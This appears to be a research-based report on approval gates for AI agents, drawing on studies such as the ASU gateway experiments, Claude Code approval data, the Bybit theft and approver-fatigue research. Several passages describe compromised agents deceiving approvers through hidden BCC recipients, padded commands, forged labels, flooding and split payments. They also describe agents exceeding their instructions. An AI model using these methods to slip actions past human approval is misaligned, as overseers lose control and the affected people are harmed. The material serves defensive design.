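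A thief who intercepts the code for a €50 payment to a plumber therefore cannot use it to send €5,000 to someone else. The rule doesn't require a particular technique, and the European Banking Authority has confirmed that the payer's own device doesn't have to compute the code.

Batch payments are harder. One code can approve a company's whole payroll if it is specific to the total and the payees. Someone asked the European Banking Authority how this could work when a file might contain thousands of account numbers. A computer can tie a code to thousands of payees as easily as to one, but hardly any payer will read them all, so payers mostly have to trust whoever prepared the file.

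The law firm Ashurst says that strong customer authentication, the procedure that produces these codes, also applies when an AI agent initiates a payment for someone or sets up a mandate for later payments. Another firm, Freshfields (2026), says providers must work out whether they can ensure that an agent's payments match the payer's instructions. Dynamic linking cannot ensure this by itself, because it ties the payment to what the payer saw, and she still has to notice if the agent ordered the wrong thing. An amount and a payee describe a payment fairly well, but an equally short summary of an email or a database change would leave out most of what matters.

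### One email through an approval gateway

Kodathala and colleagues extend the idea to every detail of an action. Their prototype, Agent Step-Up (ASU), is a gateway on a separate computer. The gateway holds the credentials for email, payments and other services, so the agent can only ask it to act.

In their example, a user asks an agent to email a weekly report to the user's boss. The agent has been compromised, and it adds a blind copy to an address that an attacker controls. The request goes through the gateway as follows:

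1. **Fix the call.** The gateway rewrites the request in a standard form, *Δ*, that lists the tool, every argument, every recipient, the user, the session and an expiry time. It puts email addresses in lower case and writes file paths out in full, so that one action cannot appear in several guises. If the request contains an argument that the tool's definition doesn't include, the gateway refuses it.
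2. **Compute the digest.** The gateway calculates *h* = SHA-256(*Δ*), a fingerprint of the whole action. Nobody knows a practical way to find a second action with the same *h*.
3. **Store the call.** If the policy requires approval, the gateway stores *Δ* and gives the agent nothing but a reference number.
4. **Render the card.** The gateway sends an approval page straight to the user's phone. It writes the card from *Δ*, not from the agent's description.
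5. **Sign.** If the user agrees, the passkey on the phone signs a challenge that the gateway has computed from *h*, the reference number and a fresh random value. An ordinary passkey can do this, because it signs whatever challenge it receives.
6. **Execute once.** When the agent returns with the reference number, the gateway marks the approval as used and executes the stored *Δ*. If the agent sends different arguments this time, the gateway refuses and nothing happens.

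Step 4 determines whether the user finds out about the blind copy. Many products would show her the agent's own description of the email, which correctly lists her boss as a recipient but omits the blind copy. The gateway's card shows both addresses in its title and includes a warning that there are two recipients. It also includes the agent's description, in a box marked as untrusted.

Kodathala and colleagues showed both versions to 15 language models acting as approvers. With randomness turned off, all 15 approved the agent's account and refused the card. One model approved the account because it matched "the user's request exactly".

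An agent can also attack the card through the values it supplies. In one test, the agent put 3,000 blank characters before a command that downloads and runs a program, to push the command off the screen. The card replaces such a string of blanks with a marker that gives its length. An agent might also name an argument "Verified by client" to make it look like the gateway's own text, so the card puts all names the agent chose in a separate section.

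The waterworks could use the same steps for a dose request. Its card should show the requested dose next to the current one, which the gateway would read from the PLC, not from the agent. The request should give the final dose, not the size of the change. If the engineer approves "raise by 4" when the dose is 10, and a colleague sets it to 14 before the command runs, the pump will go to 18, not the 14 the engineer expected.

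### What binding and display each achieved

Kodathala and colleagues compared ASU with eight other arrangements, including no approval. No people took part. The approvers were either language models or simple programs with assumed habits, so the results describe how the designs behave with a given kind of approver, not how often people catch attacks.

In 27,108 scripted trials, a fully compromised agent used one of 28 attack variants. Four attacks took place after the approval:

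- changing the arguments;
- using an approval twice;
- stretching a standing permission to cover a new recipient;
- redirecting a file link.

All four attacks succeeded every time when the approval covered a session rather than a particular action, and none succeeded against ASU. This result almost follows from the design, since the gateway executes its own stored copy, which the agent cannot change.

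Binding cannot help if the user agreed to the wrong action. To test the display, the team replayed 609 pairs of tasks from AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection. Each pair had a user's task and an injected one, and the agent claimed to be doing the user's task while it requested the injected action. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

| What the approver sees | Approver that compares the action with the task | Approver that believes the agent's account |
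|---|---|---|
| Agent's account only | 54% | 54% |
| Amount and payee only | 5% | 18% |
| Full card with the agent's account | 3% | 54% |
| Full card without the agent's account | 3% | 5% |

The first kind of approver never overlooks anything, so its 3 per cent is better than any person would manage. That 3 per cent consists of actions that the policy allowed without approval, such as fetching a web page. The second kind ignores the card whenever the agent's account is on the screen, so the full card helps this approver only if the account is removed. Real people probably fall somewhere in between. Leaving out the agent's account is safer, but the approver then loses the agent's reason for the request.

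Showing the approver only the amount and payee, as the payment rule requires, worked well in this test. It worked less well when the agent described its actions honestly and the approver sometimes overlooked details. In that case, 20 per cent of attacks succeeded, compared with 6 per cent with the full card, because the screen did not show the text of an injected email or its extra recipient.

### Language models as approvers

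Some agent products already send approvals to a language model. Kodathala and colleagues therefore tested 15 models from nine vendors on 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests. The models caught 30 per cent of the attacks from the agent's account alone and 98 per cent from the card. Every model improved with the card, and the weakest caught 90 per cent of the attacks.

When the agent hid a recipient or lied about the action, its account contained no sign of it, so no model caught these attacks. The 30 per cent therefore doesn't mean that the models judged badly. They caught 96 per cent of web addresses with a look-alike letter even without the card, because the agent's account repeated the address. With the card, they did worst when the agent had substituted a plausible value, such as an account number with two digits swapped, but still caught 88 per cent of those attacks.

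With the card, the models also refused 16 per cent of the harmless requests, compared with none when they judged from the agent's account. Most of these refusals arose because the card displayed dummy text that the team had used in place of real reports. The models gave this text as the reason for 88 of the 103 mistaken refusals, and without those the rate would be about 2 per cent. The dummy text cannot explain the high catch rate, which would still be 92 per cent if an attack counted as missed whenever the refusal mentioned the text.

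These approvers could each compare the card with the user's request, an advantage the waterworks' engineer often lacks. When the agent proposes a dose change at two in the morning, nobody has requested anything, so the engineer has nothing to compare the card with.

### A second device, repeated requests and small steps

Kodathala and colleagues measured what the phone adds by building a version of ASU that showed the same trusted card on the agent's own computer, with no phone and no signature. Its results matched the full design in 137 of 140 scripted comparisons and in all the AgentDojo comparisons. The other three differed only because the phone version let the user tick "allow similar". That option reduced the success rate of one attack from 20 per cent to zero with a fairly attentive approver, but raised it from 30 to 70 per cent with a careless one, because one tick also approved the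 later requests.

This result is weak evidence against using a separate device, because the trials never tested the main reason for using one. The agent was compromised, but the display on its computer was always accurate. Breckenridge and colleagues' proof that a trusted device is necessary assumes an agent that controls the whole computer, including the display. Kodathala and colleagues acknowledge that the two versions had to perform alike under their conditions. They still recommend the phone where the agent's computer might be compromised, or where someone may later need a signed record of the approval.

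The result suggests that a company whose approval screen shows only the agent's description of an action would gain more from fixing that screen than from moving the same text to a phone, so fixing the screen is the better first expense.

*Flooding*, in which the agent keeps sending harmful requests until the approver accepts one, worked against every design. Without limits it always succeeded. ASU's default policy allows one open request per session and locks the agent out after three refusals, but flooding still succeeded 45 to 60 per cent of the time, depending on the settings. Limits help so little because the chance that the approver makes a mistake grows with each attempt. If an approver misses one bad request in five, an agent with three attempts has about a 49 per cent chance (1 − 0.8³) of getting one through. The simulated approver's error rates are assumptions, so a real approver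 could do better or, particularly when tired, worse.

An agent can also avoid the approval step by splitting a large action into smaller ones. In one scenario, it made ten payments of $50, each too small to need approval. This always worked without a limit on the total, and never worked when the gateway set a limit of $200 or five actions in ten minutes. The European payment rule sets a similar limit. A provider may skip strong authentication for online payments of up to €30, but only while those made since the last strong authentication total no more than €100 or number no more than five.

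### Approval steps in existing agent software

Kodathala and colleagues also examined ten programs that developers use to run agents. Of the eight approval mechanisms they could test for binding, three passed, one passed partly, and four allowed someone to change what the agent executed after the user had approved it. None of the seven they could test for flooding limited the number of requests, and none of the ten produced a signed record that an outsider could check. These results describe the programs' default behavior, and a careful developer can close several of the gaps.

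Payment protocols did better at executing only the approved payment than at showing the approver exactly what it was. Google's Agent Payments Protocol rejected every attempt to alter a signed payment. However, its sample approval card shows a name the merchant chooses, while the signature covers the merchant's identification number, so two different payees can look the same.

The form-based approval feature of the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, performed worst. Payments of 10 to one account and 10,000 to another produced identical approval requests, and both went through after the user accepted. The standard already includes advice to use a different mode for sensitive actions, which would help if developers follow it.

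### The Bybit theft

Kodathala and colleagues used Tamarin, a program that checks security protocols, to prove that ASU executes only what the user approved. The proof depends on three assumptions:

- the user decides from the card and not from the agent's account;
- only the owner of the phone can register the first passkey;
- the page that shows the card shows the same action that the phone then signs.

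When they removed any one of these, Tamarin found an attack. The third is easy to overlook because a passkey does not display what it signs. The same kind of failure led to the largest cryptocurrency theft on record, although that theft did not involve an AI agent.

On 21 February 2025, the exchange Bybit lost about $1.46 billion from a *cold wallet*, an account whose keys stay on devices disconnected from the internet. Moving money required signatures from three people. They used a website run by another company, Safe, to prepare each transaction, and hardware wallets to sign it. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, reconstruct the attack from the altered code:

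1. A signer opened the website to approve what looked like a routine transfer between Bybit's own accounts.
2. Hidden code on the page kept a copy of the transfer, replaced its contents and sent the replacement to the signer's hardware wallet.
3. The signer approved, and the hardware wallet signed the replacement.
4. The code put the original transfer back on the page, so that the next signer also saw nothing unusual.
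5. With three valid signatures, the attackers submitted the transaction themselves. It replaced the program that controlled the wallet with their own, and they emptied it.

CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis* reports a matching account from Bybit's chief executive, who said the website showed a legitimate transaction while a malicious one went to the hardware wallet.

The investigators traced the altered page to Safe. The attackers compromised a developer's laptop and took over login sessions that had already passed the second identity check, according to Safe's statement about the security firm Mandiant's work, quoted in The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025). The Daily Hodl (2025) quotes a report by another firm, Verichains, that dates the change to 19 February, two days before the theft. A third firm, Sygnia, found the altered code on every computer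 the signers had used. The code took effect only for Bybit's wallet and one other address, probably the attackers' own, and the attackers restored the clean version two minutes after the theft, according to The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025). Bybit says neither Verichains nor Sygnia found any compromise of its own systems.

Binding worked in the Bybit theft, because the wallet executed exactly what three authorised people had signed. The attackers did not steal a key. They could not reach the hardware wallets, and at least some models of hardware wallet can show the data they are about to sign. An analyst quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* says the signers approved without checking the full details on the device.

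Checking might not have helped much. Rivas and colleagues compared the two signing requests in MetaMask, a browser wallet, and found that they looked much alike and that a person could not read the underlying data. The most important difference was one field that had changed from 0 to 1, which allowed outside code to run with the wallet's authority. Bybit had approved a legitimate transaction of that kind in January. The attackers had also given their function the same name and format as an ordinary token transfer, so a screen that only translated the data would have shown a transfer of zero tokens.

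Three signers provided little more protection than one, because all of them relied on the same website. Additional approvers add the most protection when each uses a separate source to check what the action is. The utility would have the same problem if two engineers approved a dose from the same gateway's page. ASU also has this weakness, since an intruder who controlled the gateway's page could show one action and have the phone sign another. The agent cannot do this directly, but the utility has to protect the gateway at least as well as the phones. A device avoids the problem if it generates the text on its own screen from the data it signs and the text is readable.

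Rivas and colleagues suggest making the action simpler. A wallet program that could only make transfers would have had no field for running outside code, and its transactions would have been easy to read. They also suggest checking each transaction against fixed rules. The attackers submitted their transaction directly, so the wallet program would have had to enforce these rules. The waterworks' gateway follows both suggestions because it accepts only a dose within a fixed range. If it accepted arbitrary commands to the PLC, the engineer would have to approve strings of numbers she could not interpret.

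### Commands that do more than their text shows

A readable command can also have effects that its approver doesn't expect. *Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026) studied this in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The tasks were harmless and nobody tried to mislead the model.

In one scenario, the user had approved one exact command for saving a snapshot of a software project. The project contained a script, of a common kind, that runs before every snapshot and adds all changed files to it. In 9 of 20 runs, the snapshot therefore included a notes file that the user had not meant to save. In ten others, the agent tried a narrower command that would have saved only the intended file, but Claude Code blocked it because it didn't match the approved text.

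Other approvals also covered more than their text suggested. In all 20 runs, an approved test command started another program that read a file outside the expected scope. In 18 of 19 runs, a second agent used a permission the user had given only to the first. But Claude Code stopped the agent every time it tried to reach a website with a tool the user had not approved.

Wang then tied each approval to the user, agent, session, tool, arguments, scope and expiry time. This stopped the second agent from borrowing a permission. It had no effect on the test command and prevented only one of the nine unwanted snapshots. In the remaining cases, the approved and executed commands were identical, and the extra effect came from programs that the command started.

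These rates don't measure how often such things happen in ordinary work, because Wang built each project to contain the trap. The study is a working draft on one product, and Wang decided what each approval should cover without asking users what they had understood. But the mechanism doesn't depend on those choices. ASU would have much the same problem with a script, since its card can show the script's name and arguments but not everything the script will do.

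"Effect binding" is therefore accurate only when the arguments determine the effect. They nearly do for a payment or a dose, but not for a script. For a script, it is often better to approve the result than the command. The agent could make the snapshot in an isolated copy of the project, and the user could review the list of changed files and approve the snapshot's fingerprint before anyone else receives it. Similarly, the engineer at the waterworks approves the fingerprint of the finished PLC program rather than the agent's request to write one.

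## How carefully people check what they approve

An approval requirement works only if the approver reads and understands the request, even when the display is accurate and each approval covers a single action. Developers of coding agents have plenty of data on this because their users answer permission prompts frequently. Nearly all the evidence therefore concerns software and office work, and none of the studies described here took place in an industrial plant.

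### What a 97 per cent approval rate means

Users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The figure was 93 per cent in an earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

Anthropic suspects that many users click without reading. This may well be true, but a high approval rate alone doesn't show it. If 10 requests in 1,000 are harmful, a perfect approver would approve 99 per cent. Someone who approves 97 per cent refuses 30 requests, which might include all 10 harmful ones or none. OpenAI's coding agent Codex can send its requests to a second AI agent instead of a person. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that this reviewer approves about 99 per cent of the requests it receives, a rate that boredom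 can't explain.

Anthropic also reports that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents. This shows that users can object, but they reject plans for many reasons unrelated to danger.

The steps people take to avoid prompts are better evidence. In the same data, 62 per cent of users had turned off the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts off. Use of full automatic approval rises from about 20 per cent among new users to over 40 per cent by 750 sessions, according to Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, so some have probably switched from approving each step to watching the work. Watching is reasonable for code that they can restore,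 but would be a poor way to supervise chemical dosing.

In a small study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read consent prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss them. A program that learned users' preferences from such clicks would treat approvals given out of fatigue as standing permission. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) similarly warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference.

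People who are careful elsewhere are not necessarily careful with approval prompts. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers, and 64 per cent said they often approve at least one type of agent action without close review. Among those who carefully review most or all of the agent's code, 61 per cent said the same. The 65 respondents who worked on safety-critical systems reported more approval without close review than the others for six of the seven types of action. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, and the survey can't show why the groups differed, but it gives no reason to assume that people in dangerous industries will take more care.

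### Tests with requests known to be bad

To measure carelessness properly, researchers have to plant a bad request and see who refuses it. Anthropic did this with 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research company for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

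This is probably the most direct measurement of approval fatigue with AI agents, but it has weaknesses. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had little to lose. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been approving fastest from the start. Anthropic also published the result to explain why it was making an automated reviewer the default. Still, even if real users caught three times as large a share of such commands as these testers did, they would miss nearly 60 per cent.

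People do better when they get more information. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one example, the user had told the agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent then asked to send the auditor a file with an ordinary name, which it had built from the raw invoices. Each volunteer used one of four displays:

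| What the approver saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The difference between the last two displays could be due to chance. Even with the best display, people approved about a quarter of the harmful requests.

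Real approvers face a harder task, because far fewer than half of the requests they see are harmful. People are well known to miss more targets in visual searches when targets are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people searching cluttered images missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when one image in a hundred did. An engineer whose agent proposes one bad dose a year would be looking for something even rarer.

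Airport security services deal with this by inserting images of fake weapons into the X-ray pictures that screeners check. The waterworks could similarly have its gateway occasionally send the engineer a harmful request that it will not execute even if she approves it. The utility would learn how often she catches such requests, and they would become less rare. If she mistakes a real one for a test, it does no harm, because she should refuse both.

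Approvers are bad at judging their own care, so asking them how carefully they checked can't replace such tests. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced a fault the automatic checks didn't detect. Participants caught and fixed 28 of 71 faults. They rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases they missed. A recent failure made them more alert, but apparently not for long. They caught 12 of 24 hidden faults in tasks straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a faultless task came in between.

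The evidence on expertise is mixed. In the same experiment, advanced programmers caught 57 per cent of the hidden faults and beginners caught 17 per cent, though the groups had only seven and six people. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people did tasks such as choosing a job candidate, using an agent that an attacker had compromised. When the screen showed an ordinary notice, 6.8 per cent of the technical professionals noticed anything odd, compared with 9.6 per cent of the others. The results may differ because finding the programming faults required skill, whereas noticing the compromised agent required people to doubt a tool that seemed to work well.

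Even useful expertise may not last. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long use of AI systems weakens the skills an overseer needs to resist *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. They draw mostly on research into other kinds of automation and AI, but the concern applies to the waterworks. An engineer there who has done nothing but approve doses for two years may no longer have much feel for what a normal dose is.

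### Login prompts and drug alerts

Older evidence about login requests sent to phones is a useful analogy for approving an AI agent's actions. In September 2022, an attacker who had an Uber contractor's password repeatedly tried to log in, and each attempt sent the contractor an approval request. According to Uber, the contractor eventually accepted one. Microsoft said that year that about 1 per cent of users accept a simple request on the first try, but gave few details of how it had measured this. At that rate, an attacker who sends one request to each of 100 employees has about a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) that at least one accepts.

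A login request is easy to judge, because the user knows whether she has just tried to log in. Accepting a false one is therefore mostly a failure of attention or patience. An agent's request can be much harder to judge, because even a wrong one may come from a task the approver started.

Doctors get many more warnings than most people get login requests, and they override a large share of them. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs and colleagues, 2006) reviewed earlier studies and found override rates of 49 to 96 per cent. *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (Nanji and colleagues, 2014) found that clinicians had overridden 52.6 per cent of about 157,000 alerts. Reviewers judged 53 per cent of a sample of these overrides appropriate, but the share ranged from 12 per cent for alerts about kidney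 function to 92 per cent for allergy alerts. The overall override rate would not have shown which kinds of alert clinicians were most often wrong to override.

Drug alerts differ from agent approvals because a doctor who ignores an alert goes ahead with her own decision, while an approver who clicks without reading goes ahead with the agent's. Drug alerts are therefore better evidence of how people respond to frequent interruptions than of how well they judge a machine's proposals.

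### Effort, time and sight of the equipment

Many people would expect an engineer to take a decision more seriously if she has to walk to a cabinet and turn a key, but no published experiment appears to have tested this with AI agents. The walk could help by reducing the number of requests, giving her time to think, or letting her see the equipment, and the evidence for each is different.

Asking people to approve fewer actions may help, but a modest reduction did not in the one experiment that tried it. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which were excessive because they went beyond the user's request. People who decided on all 18 approved 40 per cent of the excessive actions. In a second group, a language model screened the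 actions and sent people only ten, including all seven excessive ones, of which they approved 46 per cent. A third group wrote their own rules in advance and saw about 11 prompts on average. They approved 67 per cent of the excessive actions that reached them, but this result is harder to compare because their rules determined which actions they saw.

Approval wasn't always a mistake here. One of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which most people in every group allowed. The session also involved only about two minutes of decisions, while the decline among Anthropic's testers appeared after 50 prompts. We can't infer much from either result about how carefully people would check an action they approve by turning a key once a month.

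OpenAI's *Auto-review* advises customers with too many routine requests to adjust what the agent may do alone before they teach the reviewer to approve more. If a utility wants fewer requests at the waterworks, that would mean letting the agent change doses within a sensible range, so that the engineer doesn't get used to approving tiny changes.

*More time to think* is associated with better results, but it may not cause them. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the hidden fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, but some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the fault. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers who saw the chronological log took the longest, yet they approved more harmful requests than those who saw the consequence stated.

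Interrupting people seems to help somewhat. Li and colleagues found that 8.6 per cent of participants noticed a compromised agent when the screen carried a static notice, 20 per cent when it carried a persistent reminder, and 25 per cent when an alert interrupted their work. But an on-screen alert is weak evidence for the effect of a ten-minute walk. The walk could even do harm, because an engineer who has made the journey might be reluctant to refuse the change and go back with nothing done.

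*Independent sight of the equipment* has not been tested directly, but it may matter most, because in the experiments above extra facts improved decisions more reliably than extra time did. To benefit, the engineer still has to use her meter and not just read the operator screen beside the pump.

An experiment on a training simulator could separate these effects. Researchers could plant a false acidity reading and ask operators to approve or reject the resulting dose change from a phone, from the same phone after a required ten-minute wait, or beside a pump with a working meter. They could also vary how often requests arrive. Until someone does this, the claim that local authorization improves judgment rests only on plausible reasoning, unlike the claim that it blocks remote intruders.

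### Two-person approval

Another way to catch more bad requests is to require a second approver. If each approver misses 20 per cent of bad requests and their mistakes are independent, both will miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent. People who know about each other rarely work independently, though, and the benefit falls quickly when they don't:

| How the two approvers behave | Each one misses | Both miss |
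|---|---|---|
| They check independently | 20% | 4% |
| The second copies the first half the time | 20% | 12% |
| The second copies the first nine times in ten | 20% | 18% |
| Each checks less because the other is checking too | 50% | 25% |
| They check independently, but as badly as Anthropic's testers | 86% | 75% |

In the fourth case, two approvers do worse than one careful approver. In the last case, both approvers mostly click without reading, so the second adds little. Two approvers also refuse more good requests. If each wrongly refuses 5 per cent of them, together they will refuse almost 10 per cent.

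Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain drugs. Westbrook and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between Double-Checking and Medication Administration Errors*, observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. The nurses nearly always did the required second check, but rarely independently, because the first nurse usually told the second what to expect. Such checks did not measurably reduce errors compared with a check by a single nurse. Bybit's three signers had a similar problem, since they all relied on the same altered website.

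Physical authorization has been more successful in the signing ceremonies for the internet's root key, which computers use to authenticate the top level of the system that turns website names into network addresses. About four times a year, ICANN, the organisation that coordinates these names, holds a ceremony at one of two secure sites in the United States. At least three of the seven volunteers assigned to the site must help unlock the device that holds the key. The participants follow a written script, and one reads out the fingerprint of the signing request so that the others can compare it with the one on the screen. ICANN streams the whole ceremony to the public.

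These ceremonies mainly prevent one insider from using the key alone. They require little judgement, because everyone can compare a fingerprint for themselves, and they are rare enough that people pay attention. Approving a chemical dose takes more judgement, because two people can agree on the number and both be wrong about whether it is safe.

Open Security Architecture's *Industrial Control Systems* recommends two-person approval for safety-critical configuration changes and links it to a requirement in the IEC 62443 standards. The IEC standard advises against requiring this approval when an immediate response is needed, such as in an emergency shutdown.

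At the waterworks, an operator could measure the acidity at the pump while the engineer checks the proposed dose against the plant's records. Each could enter a decision before seeing the other's.

### Automated approvers

Given these results, some developers would rather hand most approvals to a program. The strongest evidence for this comes from the experiment with 1,053 testers, in which Anthropic's automated reviewer, a language model that checks each action before the agent can take it, blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands. Its performance didn't decline over a session. In an earlier test on 10,000 real actions by the company's staff, Anthropic found that the full system blocked only 0.4 per cent of the harmless ones. The language models that Kodathala and colleagues tested also caught nearly all attacks when they saw the exact action.

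Other evidence for automatic review is weaker. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with automatic review. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. None of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded with automatic review on, but fewer than 1 in 1,000 succeeded against the latest Claude models with no reviewer, so the models themselves account for most of the resistance to these attacks.

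The main objection is that the reviewer may make the same mistakes as the agent, because it may be a similar model with similar training and may read the same malicious text. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* therefore recommends that fixed rules, not a language model exposed to the same untrusted content, decide which actions need a person's approval. Anthropic instead hides the agent's explanations and tool results from the reviewer, so that neither the agent nor an injected instruction can easily influence the reviewer.

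This doesn't remove every shared mistake. When Anthropic tested the reviewer on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, the reviewer missed 17 per cent. It usually recognised that the action was dangerous but, like the agent, read too much into the user's words and wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

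Like a human approver, an automated reviewer that sees only the text of a command can miss the effects of programs the command starts. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a reviewer that first runs the command in an isolated copy of the workspace and looks at the effects. With this reviewer, harmful outcomes occurred in 7.8 per cent of cases where the harm was hidden inside other programs, compared with at least 35.3 per cent for each of six existing systems. A water utility cannot copy its town's water supply, so it would need a good simulation to test a chemical dose this way.

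In Anthropic's experiment, having a person check the commands that the automated reviewer let through would have added little. The reviewer let through 116 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of them, or 5 per cent, compared with 15 per cent of the commands that the reviewer blocked. This may be because the commands that the reviewer missed looked harmless to the testers too.

A careful expert could do much better, and Anthropic says its reviewer is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". The waterworks could sensibly use a model to stop requests that look wrong, but not to approve a dose outside the permitted range. If a faulty sensor gives the agent a wrong reading, a reviewer that reads the same sensor will probably accept the same wrong dose. A second sensor, with a fixed rule that blocks the change when the two readings disagree,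 would catch that error more cheaply than another model and would work at night when nobody is there to check.

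## Delay, staffing and the harm of waiting

If the waterworks' agent requests a new dose at two in the morning, water keeps flowing to the town at the old dose while the on-call engineer wakes up, reads the request and, if the rule requires local approval, drives in. Requiring approval delays harmless requests as well as harmful ones, and nearly all requests are harmless.

### Where the time goes

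For one such request, the delay might look like this:

| Part of the delay | Approval by phone | Approval at the pump |
|---|---|---|
| Machine processing | Under 0.01 seconds | Under 0.01 seconds |
| Notification | 5 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Waiting for her to notice | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Travel | None | 30 minutes |
| Reading and deciding | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Total | About 7 minutes | About 37 minutes |

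Only the first row is based on a measurement. Kodathala and colleagues found that their gateway took 3.5 milliseconds to process a call that needs approval and 3.4 milliseconds to check the passkey's signature, not counting network delays. The other figures are assumptions about a small town, but no plausible change to them would make the computing time matter. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a proposal for approval gates on robots controlled by language models, also treats the supervisors' response time as the likely bottleneck.

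The time before the engineer notices an alert varies most, and she then needs more time to understand the situation. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends measuring the time until a person acknowledges a handoff separately from the time until that person is competently in control, and recording what the agent does meanwhile. An engineer who acknowledges an alert at 2:05 may need another ten minutes to find out how the acidity has changed since midnight.

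Two-person approval takes as long as the slower person takes to respond. If two engineers each respond within ten minutes 90 per cent of the time, and their response times are unrelated, both will respond within ten minutes 81 per cent of the time.

Much office work can tolerate such delays. Of 20 deployed agents studied in detail in *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), only five had to respond in real time. For the rest, response times of minutes were acceptable because the same work could take people days. In programming, the interruptions may be a bigger problem than the time spent waiting. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* notes that under the default prompts a developer can't start a large task and walk away. Among business customers that adopted automatic review, people using it submit about 25 per cent more code changes, according to Anthropic, though they may differ from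 other users in other ways.

### How many approvers a busy agent needs

A company with many agents may need a team of approvers. The login company Okta describes a load of 5,000 agent operations a minute, of which 5 in 10,000 need review, or 150 reviews an hour. The load and the review rate are both assumptions by a vendor that sells automated authorization as the alternative to human review. Okta derived the load from the rate limits of large model providers, so it reflects what agents could do rather than any company's actual use.

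If each review takes two minutes, 150 reviews fill all the working time of five people. Five would still be too few, because requests don't arrive evenly and a backlog would never clear. *SARC* (2026), a framework for building rules into agent systems, uses a standard queueing formula for the average wait:

*W* = *P* / (*cμ* − *λ*)

Here *λ* is the number of requests that arrive per minute (2.5), *μ* is the number of requests each approver can finish per minute (0.5), and *c* is the number of approvers. *P* is the probability that all approvers are busy when a new request arrives, calculated with the Erlang C formula. The model assumes that requests arrive at random and that review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones.

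| Approvers | Share of time busy | Chance of having to wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | – | Grows without limit |
| 6 | 83% | 59% | 70 seconds |
| 7 | 71% | 32% | 19 seconds |
| 8 | 63% | 17% | 7 seconds |

The wait stays short because the seven people are idle for 29 per cent of their time, so cutting one to reduce idle time would lengthen it. If the agents run day and night, each seat must be staffed for 168 hours a week, which takes a little over four full-time people. Six seats therefore need about 25 people and seven need about 29, before allowing for holidays and sick leave.

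Local authorization makes staffing harder because approvers at different sites cannot cover for one another. Suppose six plants split the same 150 requests equally and each has one approver. Each approver is as busy as in the team of six, but the average wait rises from 70 seconds to ten minutes, because a request at one plant has to wait for that plant's approver even if an approver at another plant is free.

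The formula also underestimates delays when requests arrive in bursts. In five of the agent programs that Kodathala and colleagues tested, a single model turn produced 20 requests at once. Six approvers who each took exactly two minutes per request would need eight minutes to clear them, even if no others arrived.

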